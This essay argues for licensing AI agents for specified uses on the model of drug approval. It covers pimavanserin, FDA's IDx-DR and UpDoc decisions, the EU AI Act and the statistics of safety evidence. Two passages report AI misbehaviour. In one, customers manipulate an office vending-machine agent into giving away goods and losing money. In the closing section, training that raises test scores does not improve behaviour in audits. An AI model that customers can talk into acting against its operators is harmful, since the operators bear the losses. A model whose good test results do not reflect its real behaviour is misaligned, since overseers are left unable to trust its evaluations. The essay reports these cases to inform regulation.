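# Licensing AI agents for specified uses, on the model of drug approval

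## How drug approval works and what an AI safety case is

Drug approval is the procedure by which a government agency decides whether a company may sell a medicine, and for which patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency and dozens of national regulators do it elsewhere. In recent years researchers, companies and legislators have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. One version would license each AI agent for particular jobs in particular institutions. AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools and taking actions, with some independence from human direction. The idea borrows from two traditions that developed separately, drug approval and the safety case, which is a kind of written argument that British nuclear engineers were using by the 1960s.

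### One drug, from the laboratory to the label

Pimavanserin, which Acadia Pharmaceuticals sells as Nuplazid, treats hallucinations and delusions. It is a useful example because the FDA approved it for patients with one disease and then twice refused to extend the approval to other patients.

A firm needs permission before it gives a new drug to people. According to *Step 3*, FDA's public guide to clinical research, the firm files an Investigational New Drug application with its animal results, manufacturing information and trial plans. FDA then has 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", though it rarely imposes one. Animal studies can take years. For example, researchers gave pimavanserin to mice and rats daily for two years and found no increase in tumours. At many times the human exposure, the drug damaged rats' lungs and kidneys and killed some of them, but it is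 unclear whether this matters for people.

Trials in people come in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, over several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred people who have the disease, for up to two years. These trials are too small to settle whether the drug works, but they provide more safety data and help researchers design phase 3, which is meant to settle the question. Phase 3 trials involve 300 to 3,000 patients and last one to four years. They provide most of the safety data, since rare or slow side effects only show up in larger and longer studies. By FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, a third of those get past phase 2, and 25% to 30% of the remainder get past phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred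 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three.

Pimavanserin's decisive phase 3 trial was smaller and shorter than those ranges suggest. Investigators randomly assigned 199 people with Parkinson's disease and psychotic symptoms to six weeks of the drug or a placebo. Raters who did not know which treatment each patient had received scored the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 45. Scores fell by 5.8 points on the drug and 2.7 on placebo. Symptoms disappeared in about 14% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo. The investigators admitted only patients who scored at least 21 on a standard 30-point test of mental function, so the trial offered no direct evidence about people with severe dementia.

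The firm next gathers its trial results, manufacturing data and proposed label wording into a new drug application, a large dossier on which the regulator bases its decision. FDA advises firms in its guide to have two large controlled trials before they apply, but it makes exceptions. When it announced the approval of pimavanserin in 2016, it cited a single trial of 199 people. A panel of outside advisers had already voted 12 to 2 that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, according to Acadia Pharmaceuticals' *FDA Advisory Committee Votes 12 to 2* (2016). FDA can also approve some drugs on incomplete evidence, on condition that the firm gathers more.

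What FDA approves is a drug together with a document, the label. The current one for pimavanserin, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026), opens with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about deaths among elderly patients with dementia who take antipsychotic drugs. Over a typical ten-week trial about 4.5% of such patients died on a drug of this class, against 2.6% on placebo. Then comes the indication, the disease and patients for which the drug is approved: "hallucinations and delusions associated with Parkinson's disease psychosis". The rest of the label includes:

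- the dose, 34 mg once a day, or 10 mg for patients on certain medicines that slow the drug's breakdown;
- the contraindications, meaning the patients who must not take it, here anyone with a known allergy to it;
- warnings, among them an effect on heart rhythm that rules out combining it with several other drugs;
- the populations for whom evidence is missing or negative. There are no data on pregnant women, and a trial in 237 children with autism found no benefit for irritability.

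The last item is easy to overlook. A label is partly a record of where the testing stopped.

A firm still has obligations after its product is approved. The regulator can order further trials, inspect factories, collect reports of harm, change the label and take the product off the market (Carpenter and Ezell, *An FDA for AI?*, 2024). Doctors and patients have reported rashes, swelling of the tongue, falls and aggression in people taking pimavanserin. These reports cannot give reliable rates, because they are voluntary and the number of users is uncertain. In April 2018 FDA opened a review of deaths and falls among users. The review was difficult partly because patients with Parkinson's psychosis are mostly old and already very ill (Stone, *Tracked Safety Issue (TSI) Integrated Review Memorandum*, 2018). That September, the agency concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks (Acadia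 Pharmaceuticals, *FDA Issues Statement Reaffirming the Positive Benefit-Risk Profile of Nuplazid*, 2018).

### The same drug, refused for another disease

Psychosis is also common in Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, and in June 2020 Acadia asked the FDA to extend the approval to psychosis in dementia generally. Its main evidence came from a trial in which 392 patients with various dementias began taking pimavanserin. Those who improved then either stayed on the drug or switched to a placebo, without knowing which, and the investigators measured how soon their symptoms returned. Patients who stayed on the drug did so clearly better that the investigators stopped the trial early.

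FDA refused the application in April 2021. Farchione and her colleagues at the agency later explained why (Farchione, *FDA Opening Remarks*, 2022). The overall result seemed to come from the 35 patients with Parkinson's dementia, whom the drug's approved use already covered. Among the 123 patients with Alzheimer's, by far the largest group, the difference from placebo was not statistically significant.

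Acadia reapplied for Alzheimer's psychosis alone, a narrower use, relying mainly on an older trial of 181 nursing-home residents in Britain. After six weeks, patients on the drug had improved by 1.8 points more than those on placebo, on a 24-point scale. The secondary measures showed no notable difference, and by the ninth week neither did the main one. The company also argued that the two psychoses were so closely related that the 2016 approval should count as evidence. In its briefing document for the advisers, FDA (2022) said its psychiatry division disagreed. BioSpace's *Acadia’s Alzheimer’s Drug Voted Down by FDA Advisory Committee* reported that the advisers voted 9 to 3 against the drug. In August 2022 FDA refused again and, according to Acadia Pharmaceuticals, recommended another trial.

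The drug was the same throughout, and the symptoms were more or less the same. Acadia's problem was weak evidence of benefit rather than safety, since the new trials had turned up little about safety that FDA did not already know. The firm lacked good evidence that the drug helped Alzheimer's patients, which is weaker than having evidence that it does not help them. The dementia trial was never large enough to test each disease separately, and Acadia thought the results were uneven because the Parkinson's patients' other medicines made them relapse faster on placebo. But the burden of proof lay with the firm, so an unanswered question counted against it. Doctors could still prescribe the drug to Alzheimer's patients "off label", outside the approved use, but Acadia could not market it for them.

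FDA approves a drug for a particular use because the same chemical can harm one group of patients, help a second and do nothing for a third. Whether it is safe and works therefore depends on who takes it and for what. FDA's letters approving two later applications for pimavanserin, for example, approved them "for use as recommended in the enclosed agreed-upon labeling text".

### Approval regulation

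Carpenter and Ezell call regimes of this kind "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Plenty of regulation includes only the testing requirement or only the power to refuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the government, but did not make release depend on those results.

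Carpenter and Ezell argue that required testing and the approval decision strengthen each other. The regulator can dictate how firms run their tests because it needs the results to decide. Firms test more than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard for release is likely to be higher than their own. A drug company also expects to submit another product before long, so it has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

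Most of the FDA-style proposals that the two review concern "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They would license the development of a model, its release, or the data centres behind it. Licensing agents by use would apply to a smaller unit, an agent in a specified use.

### Agents and safety cases

An AI agent usually consists of a language model connected to software tools. Someone gives it a goal. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database, sending a message or running a program, then receives the result and chooses the next action, repeating this until it finishes or a person stops it. How much harm the agent can do depends on the model, which tools it has, whose records it can change and who checks its work. The developer is the firm that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, such as a hospital or a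 bank. The deployer is often not involved in building it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), regulators had traditionally assured safety by making firms follow detailed design rules, but a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts about whether firms that followed the rules were thinking hard enough about their own hazards. Under a safety case approach, the firm must explain why its system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until the firm has made a convincing argument. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators in some countries already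 have to approve the safety case before they license a facility.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, distinguish three elements. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is whatever establishes the facts: test results, simulations, operating records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. People tend to skip the argument, and Feakins and colleagues criticise an AI safety case template for exactly that, because its authors set test results directly under a claim with nothing to explain why those results were enough. An invented example, for an agent that reschedules hospital appointments, shows the three at their smallest:

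- Claim: in this outpatient clinic, version 2 of the agent will push an urgent patient past the referral deadline in fewer than one in 10,000 bookings.
- Argument: the agent can cause such a delay only by moving an appointment; the booking software refuses to move an urgent one past its deadline; and a clerk checks daily that urgent referrals carry the urgent mark.
- Evidence: a replay of 40,000 past bookings with no late move, and an audit of three months of the clerk's checks.

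If the clinic stops employing the clerk, the argument fails even though the agent hasn't changed, so the claim should specify the setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI that controls robots, gives a fuller list of what the top claim should identify, including the model version, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues would add the changes that require a new case, any expiry date, and the uses the case doesn't cover (their example is medical diagnosis).

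They do not think a safety case has to be this narrow. They expect frontier models usually to be released widely, with many people using them for whatever they like. But they concede that nobody can check every way such a system might cause harm, and that developers may have to fall back on safety cases for specific applications, which are the kind that licensing by use needs.

Real cases are much longer than three lines, and they include reasons for doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked example for a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp. Alongside claims and evidence, the example lists "defeaters", the things that could undo a claim. It concludes only that, once the specified controls are in place and the evidence has come in, someone could make the case that the agent is safe to deploy.

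Engineers also expect a safety case to last as long as the system does. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to write theirs at release, after testing has found no problem. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a record of test flights without a crash would not be enough. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work; practitioners mostly think they are effective, but critics say they can give false assurance.

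A safety case also covers less than a drug application, which must show that the drug works. Acadia failed to show this for pimavanserin in 2021 and 2022. A developer could make a sound safety case for an agent that is harmless but not very useful, unless doing the job badly would itself be dangerous, as with an agent that prescribes medicines.

The proposal combines drug approval with safety cases. Anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent would submit a safety case for a stated use, and a regulator would examine it and grant or refuse a licence. The licence would define a licensed use, the counterpart of a drug's indication, by specifying the task, setting, users, tools, human supervision and model version. It would permit only uses that the safety case covers. After release, the licence holder would have to monitor the agent and report harm, and the regulator could narrow or withdraw the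 licence.

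## Describing the use for which an agent is licensed

Pimavanserin's indication is only eight words long. The FDA can be that brief because doctors broadly agree on what Parkinson's disease psychosis is, and because the rest of the label gives the dose and warnings. There are no similarly settled terms for what AI agents do. "Assists with benefit applications" could describe an agent that corrects spelling or one that stops a family's rent payments. A licence for an agent therefore has to specify much more than an indication does, and the whole drug label is a better guide to what the licence should contain.

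### From a drug's label to an agent's licence

The condition a drug treats corresponds to the agent's task, and the patients correspond to the people whose affairs the agent handles. The second match is imperfect because a patient takes the drug, while someone applying for a benefit may never see the agent that a member of staff uses to handle the application. The licence therefore has to identify both the people affected and the users.

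A licence also needs to state who the agent may be used for in each task. FDA had approved Insulet's SmartAdjust, a technology that automates insulin dosing, for people aged two and over with type 1 diabetes. When it extended the approval to type 2 diabetes, it included only adults. A regulator could similarly extend an agent's licence to a second task, but for a narrower group of people than the first.

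Dose corresponds, less obviously, to how much the agent can do, which depends on its tools, what it may change as well as read, and how many cases it handles in a day. A mistaken note in a file does little damage if a caseworker reads it before acting, but the same mistake by an agent that can stop payments may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Doses also vary between patients, as pimavanserin's does. A licence could likewise let an agent calculate an award in simple cases but only collect documents in complicated ones.

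In an agent's licence, the contraindications on a drug label become excluded cases. These are useful only if somebody can recognise the case before the agent starts work on it. A doctor can ask a patient about allergies, but an office needs a box on the application form, a mark in the register or a person who sorts the post to identify excluded cases.

The institution and its supervision of the agent have weaker counterparts on a drug label. A pimavanserin tablet is the same in a well-run clinic as in a badly run one, although the quality of care differs. The main supervision is that a doctor must prescribe it. An agent's safety may depend much more directly on who checks its work. The model version has no real counterpart, because a drug's active molecule stays the same from year to year, while a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

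### A licence for a housing-benefit agent

Suppose a city's housing-benefit office has eight caseworkers and receives about 600 new applications a month. It wants an agent to do the routine checking. The licence below is invented for this example.

- Task: check new applications for missing documents, compare the stated rent, income and household with official records, calculate the entitlement under the current rules, and draft a recommendation with reasons.
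- People affected: adults who rent their home in the city and live on wages, a pension or other benefits, together with their households.
- Users: caseworkers employed by the office who have completed two days' training on the agent.
- Tools and permissions: the agent may read the application and the population and income records of that household only. It may write in a draft field and send up to two standard letters asking for missing documents. It has no access to the payment system and cannot issue a decision. It may handle at most 40 applications a day.
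- Institution: this city's housing-benefit office, on days when at least four trained caseworkers are working. The office must keep an appeals procedure and a way to apply without the agent.
- Human supervision: a caseworker reads the file and decides every application. No caseworker reviews more than ten drafts a day. A second caseworker checks every proposed refusal, and the team leader can switch the agent off.
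- Excluded cases: self-employed applicants, people whose address is confidential because of domestic violence, applications under investigation for fraud, appeals, and the recovery of overpaid benefit. The office's software sends these to a caseworker before the agent opens them.
- Not tested: applications with supporting documents in a foreign language. The agent may list these documents but may not rely on them.
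- Version: release 3.1 of the agent, with the language model, instructions and tool settings on which the developer based the safety case.

Some of these terms are much easier to enforce than others. The office's software can block the agent from the payment system whatever the agent attempts. The exclusion of self-employed people works only if applicants describe their work correctly, and someone who drives a taxi at weekends may not think of himself as self-employed. A caseworker could satisfy the term "a caseworker decides every application" by approving a hundred without reading them, which is why drafts are limited to ten a day, though a tired caseworker can still skim all ten.

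The licence combines a cap of 40 applications with a minimum of four caseworkers because four people reviewing ten drafts each can only just keep up. If a flu outbreak leaves three at work, the office is outside its licence and has to stop using the agent, because the safety case is based on four.

### Two AI indications that FDA has written

FDA has already written descriptions of this kind for medical software. The best-documented early one is for IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. FDA authorised it in April 2018, and the manufacturer has since renamed it LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first AI system in any field of medicine that FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a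 clinician also interpreting the image. It isn't an agent in this reference's sense, because it only analyses photographs and returns a result. But it replaced a specialist's judgement, so FDA had to decide where that was acceptable.

According to FDA's summary of the decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the software to detect "more than mild" retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera. This indication covers the task, the users, the people affected and the equipment. The setting appears only in the labelling, which specifies primary care clinics and patients without visual symptoms. The warnings rule out using the software to look for glaucoma or other eye diseases, or to find out whether someone has diabetes.

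IDx, the manufacturer, tested the system under nearly the same conditions. It enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye, and each received one four-hour training session. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients with different equipment, and three expert readers graded those images without seeing the software's results.

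Of the 819 participants whose results the investigators could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy by the experts' grading, and the software found 173 of them, or 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, or 89.5%. The investigators had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar to see more disease, and correcting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets the company had discussed with FDA beforehand, 85% and 82.5%, though the uncertainty range for the detection rate, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below its target. Forty participants had no complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its detection rate would have been 80.7%.

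An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop and attribute it partly to a stricter comparison, since the expert readers in the clinic trial had images covering more than twice as much of the retina. They also point out that clinic staff with four hours' training took poorer photographs than professionals, and that laboratory studies tend to use selected patients. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed. An indication based on the laboratory figure would have led primary care clinics to expect a detection rate that nobody had shown in that setting.

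Some evidence also supports the glaucoma warning. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software flagged only five of them, and it flagged those five for retinopathy. The investigators did not design the trial to measure this, and the numbers are tiny. But a patient who hears that the test found nothing could easily conclude that her eyes are healthy, even though the software checked for only one disease.

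UpDoc is closer to an AI agent. It talks with adults who have type 2 diabetes and tells them how much insulin to take. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the FDA issued its clearance letter on 23 December 2025 and that the company announced the clearance the following June, which the company called the first for medical software using patient-facing large language models.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes the use. A clinician sets a treatment plan in a web portal, specifying the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and can do so by voice or text. The software then works out the next instruction from the clinician's plan. The software is available only on prescription, for use in healthcare settings and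 at home, and FDA excludes patients with type 1 diabetes. According to another law firm, Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

This division of labour limits what the language model can get wrong, but errors in the conversation can still cause harm. If a patient says 118 and the software records 180, a correct algorithm will work from the wrong number. In its summary, FDA reports no error rate for the conversation and does not mention a language model, although it calls one component the "UpDoc Agent". A reader therefore cannot tell from the summary which model UpDoc uses. The housing-benefit licence would be badly incomplete if it also failed to identify the model.

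UpDoc's evidence also differed in kind from IDx-DR's. UpDoc went through the 510(k) route, in which a firm shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA compared it with an earlier insulin-dosing product, d-Nav, and found that the two had the same intended use, users and settings. FDA's summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company submitted software documentation and usability studies, in which patients and clinicians showed that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. Digital Health Insights describes a 2023 trial in which the underlying technology improved blood-sugar control and shortened the time patients took to reach the right insulin dose, compared with standard care, but FDA does not cite that trial in its summary. A precise description of a use is therefore little guide to how thoroughly the product has been tested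 in that use.

### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

European law already makes a firm's duties depend on a description of use. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, attaches its heaviest ordinary duties to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use the provider (roughly, the developer) intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The regulator looks for this purpose in the instructions, the technical documentation and the advertising, so a provider cannot limit it in the manual while advertising broader uses.

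AI systems enter the high-risk category either through products that already need outside safety assessment or through a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential public services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include housing benefits among those services. One of the Commission's examples is a system that assesses a claim for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The housing-benefit agent does much the same, so in an EU city it would almost certainly be high-risk.

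Giving the caseworker the final say would not change that. In the Commission's reading, a provider cannot take a system out of the category by adding a person to the process, because human involvement does not alter the system's purpose. Systems that only translate applications, or summarise medical reports that the case handler must then check, can qualify for an exemption. The developer could not get this exemption by splitting the housing agent into a document reader, a calculator and a letter writer and calling each one minor, because the Commission assesses linked components as one system when together they influence the decision. It explicitly applies this rule to agentic AI.

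Many agents are offered without a specified use. The European Commission proposes that if a provider presents such a system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose should be treated as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service would not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Any limits would have to be clear, concrete and the same in all the provider's materials.

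This text still seems to be a draft as of early December 2026. The European Commission published it on 19 May. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The rules it interprets are not yet in force either. They were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments in June. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, now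 lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An intended purpose resembles a drug's indication, but the provider writes it. The provider also judges whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. By contrast, the FDA and the drug company agree on the wording of a drug's label before the drug goes on sale. Licensing by use would combine the European idea that the description should include context with the American requirement that the regulator approve the description.

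### Two hospitals, one description

The safety case for the appointment-rescheduling agent relied on a clerk's daily check of urgent referrals. Two hospitals could use the same booking software and both have such a clerk. In the first, the clerk checks 40 referrals and phones the referring doctor when something looks wrong. In the second, the clerk covers three clinics and scans a list of 300 referrals before lunch. Both hospitals fit the description "a clerk checks daily", but the safety argument holds only in the first.

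An agent can behave differently in two workplaces even when its task is the same. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a small but real example, in which Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The customers there were different, and they found the agent easy to manipulate. A licence for "running a vending machine in an office" would have covered both places.

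IDx-DR provides some evidence to the contrary. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their ten clinics. This may be because the company had standardised the staff's work, giving everyone the same training and using software to flag photographs that were too poor to use. The FDA then required a training programme for all devices of this type. The finding is limited evidence, though, because the study included only 198 patients with the disease, about 20 per clinic, and would have detected only a large difference.

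The best remedy is probably to write staffing into the licence as a number, as the housing-benefit licence does with its ten drafts a day. The hospitals' licence might limit each clerk to checking 50 referrals a day and give the clerk authority to stop the agent. Such wording can't cover everything that matters, since a junior clerk may have that authority but never dare to use it.

### An assistant with no set purpose

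A general assistant that answers email, searches files and fills in forms has no specific task to name in the first line of a licence. If it were a drug, the regulator could not approve it, because the firm would have no indication to propose. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, the provider of an unrestricted assistant takes on the high-risk duties. Both approaches give the provider a reason to say what the product is for.

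The Commission's test of "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" excludes very little once models are capable. A good general assistant can read a housing-benefit application and suggest an answer even if nobody designed it to. Most cases then depend on what the provider says about the product, and a careful provider can exclude benefit decisions in every document it publishes while knowing that some caseworkers will paste applications into the assistant anyway. Under the Act, this is reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is by definition outside the intended purpose.

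A regulator could license particular configurations of the assistant rather than the assistant itself. The city's office would get a licence for the assistant with specified instructions, access to two registers and no access to payments. The same model could still draft emails elsewhere without a licence. This suits how companies build agents, by adding tools to a general model, but it assumes that the configuration confines the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt the AI Act's similar assumption that one can draw a meaningful boundary around a system when it is deployed. Agents plan their own steps and adapt as they go, so a description of the task may not predict what they do. That seems right about the task, but less so about permissions. An agent told to assess applications may do so in ways nobody foresaw. It cannot stop a payment through a system it has no way to reach, although it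 can still mislead the caseworker who does have access.

### A licence for every customer

The housing-benefit licence names one city. If 300 cities want the agent, the regulator faces 300 applications, most of them nearly identical.

FDA's device decisions show the burden that narrow descriptions create and some ways to reduce it. IDx-DR's indication named a single camera. To pair the system with a cheaper handheld camera, the manufacturer funded a further study at eight primary care practices from March to November 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. The manufacturer also had to take a new software version, 2.3, back to FDA, although Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that it detected 87.7% of cases against 87.4% for the old one. The camera restriction was reasonable because the handheld camera takes one picture of each eye instead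 of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view, and any of these differences could plausibly make the software miss disease. The benefit to patients of restricting the software version is harder to see given the results, though nobody could have known them before the comparison.

FDA agreed in advance to six kinds of change to UpDoc, including new languages, newly approved insulins and new ways of entering the same data. The six do not include replacing the language model. Each change must pass specified tests and must not alter the fixed dosing logic.

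The FDA can also reuse a description. When it authorised IDx-DR, it created a category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with standing requirements for testing, training and labelling. In 2022 it cleared a rival product from Aeye Health. According to Innolitics, this product had the same indication and used the same camera. Aeye did not have to define the use again, but it still had to produce its own accuracy figures.

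A regulator could test each term in the description of the housing agent's use by asking whether the safety argument would still hold if that term changed. The regulator would drop the name of the city but keep the benefit rules, the registers, the minimum staffing and the limit on drafts, because an error in any of these could produce a wrong refusal. The licence might then cover any municipal office that applies the same national rules and uses the same registers, once the office has filled in a short schedule giving its staffing, its appeals procedure and the person who can switch the agent off. Before agreeing to that, the regulator would want evidence that offices fitting the description get similar results, which a trial in one city cannot provide.

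## Whether safety evidence from one use carries over to another

A trial of the housing-benefit agent in one city does not show how well it would work in another. This matters only if an agent's safety varies with its setting, as licensing by use assumes. If an agent that was safe in one job were reliably safe in any other, a regulator could test it once and let anyone use it for anything. Drug regulators have decades of evidence on the equivalent assumption about medicines. Most of the evidence about agents dates from 2026, and it is mixed.

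### Why a drug may fail in other patients

A trial measures what a drug did for the people who took part. Other patients may clear the drug from the body more slowly, take a second medicine that interferes with it, or have a disease that looks similar but has a different cause. Investigators often exclude such people to get a clearer result. The pimavanserin trial, for instance, admitted nobody with severe dementia.

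A drug can also have the same effects in two groups and still help one and harm the other. Suppose a heart drug prevents a third of sudden deaths but kills 2% of the people who take it. Among 100 patients with a 15% risk of sudden death, it prevents five deaths and causes two. Among 100 patients with a 3% risk, it prevents one and still causes two. These numbers are invented, but cardiologists faced a similar question in the 1980s. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to save lives.

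A pilot study compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients. According to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the study was too small to show any effect on deaths, but its results were encouraging enough for a full trial. That trial, known as CAST, began enrolling in June 1987. Its investigators first checked whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to continue the drug or take a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the placebo.

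In the encainide and flecainide part of the trial, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from disturbed heart rhythm. The American College of Cardiology, in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), concluded that doctors should give neither drug to heart-attack survivors whose extra beats cause few or no symptoms, even though both drugs may suppress the beats at first.

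The two groups did not differ in fainting, non-fatal rhythm disturbances or the need for a pacemaker, so a doctor watching for milder signs of trouble would have had no warning. This casts doubt on judging an agent's safety by counting near misses.

CAST exposed a bad measure more than a bad transfer of evidence from one group of patients to another. The trial did not compare patients with mild and dangerous rhythm disturbances, so its results don't show whether the drugs would have helped patients with dangerous ones. Developers of agents could easily make the same mistake of relying on a bad measure. A developer who shows that an agent calculates more awards correctly has not yet shown that fewer families wrongly lose their benefit.

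Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, looked more directly at whether safety evidence carries over, using ordinary prescribing. They worked in Quebec because doctors there must record the reason for every new prescription. Physicians elsewhere usually don't have to, which is partly why nobody had done such a study in adults before, according to The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown*. The team followed 46,021 primary care patients, who started 151,305 courses of a drug from 2005 to 2009. Doctors recorded 3,484 adverse events.

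Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 months of treatment when they took a drug for an approved use and 19.7 when they took it off-label. After adjusting for differences between patients and drugs, the researchers estimated that the risk was 44% higher in off-label use (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%). The risk was 54% higher than in approved use when the off-label use lacked strong scientific evidence. For off-label uses that had strong evidence, the risk was 10% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

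This is about the best support medicine offers for the premise. Whether somebody has tested the drug in that use seems to matter much more than whether the use appears on the label. The finding calls for caution, though, because doctors may turn to an off-label drug when a patient is sicker or the approved treatments have failed, and researchers can adjust only for what the records contain. The interval for well-supported off-label use runs from 12% below the approved-use risk to 38% above it, so a fair-sized increase remains possible. The absolute difference was also small, about seven extra events in 10,000 months of treatment, and the study did not measure how many of these patients the drugs helped.

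### What a clean record proves

Trials can miss a rare harm even in the patients they do include. If the harm doesn't occur in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

Let p be the chance that any one case goes wrong, and suppose that the cases are independent. The chance that none of n cases goes wrong is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A high p would make a clean run very unlikely. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

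(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For n = 3,000, the upper end of FDA's range for phase 3 trials, the bound is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If a million people later took the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer a harm that no trial participant experienced. A side effect that affects one patient in 2,000 would have a 22% chance of not appearing in the trial.

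The same arithmetic applies to agents. In the safety case for the appointment-rescheduling agent, the claim of fewer than one late urgent booking in 10,000 rested on 40,000 replayed bookings with no late urgent bookings among them. That is just enough, because 3/40,000 is about one in 13,000; 20,000 bookings would have been too few. A run of 100 patients without an error, the length of the most closely supervised stage in one of Utah's prescribing pilots, rules out only error rates above about 3%.

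The rule depends on two assumptions. One is that the cases are independent, but an agent's errors are more uniform than patients' reactions to a drug. If the housing-benefit agent misreads one payslip from an employer, it will probably misread the rest, so 500 payslips from that employer may provide little more evidence than one.

The other assumption is that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose the office checks 3,000 applications and finds no wrongful refusal, but only 30 of them came from people with irregular working hours. The bound for that group is 3/30, or 10%. The trial gives no bound for a group that did not appear in it, or for an office in another country. Anyone who wants to apply the figure to either has to argue separately that the two situations are alike.

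### How an agent's behaviour changes with the setting

Developers use alignment training to make a model behave as they intend, but they cannot train it on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) studied how far the effects of this training spread, using older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, although that is a different task from giving advice. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

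Training the model directly on cases like those in the test raised its test score but did not improve its results in separate audits. A regulator who saw only the test scores would have had trouble telling whether the model had learned to behave well in general or only in cases like those in the test.

Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in December. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a practitioner's overall judgement, and he gives no failure rate. It is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found that only some kinds of training carry over. But neither source would let a regulator predict which new setting will cause trouble.

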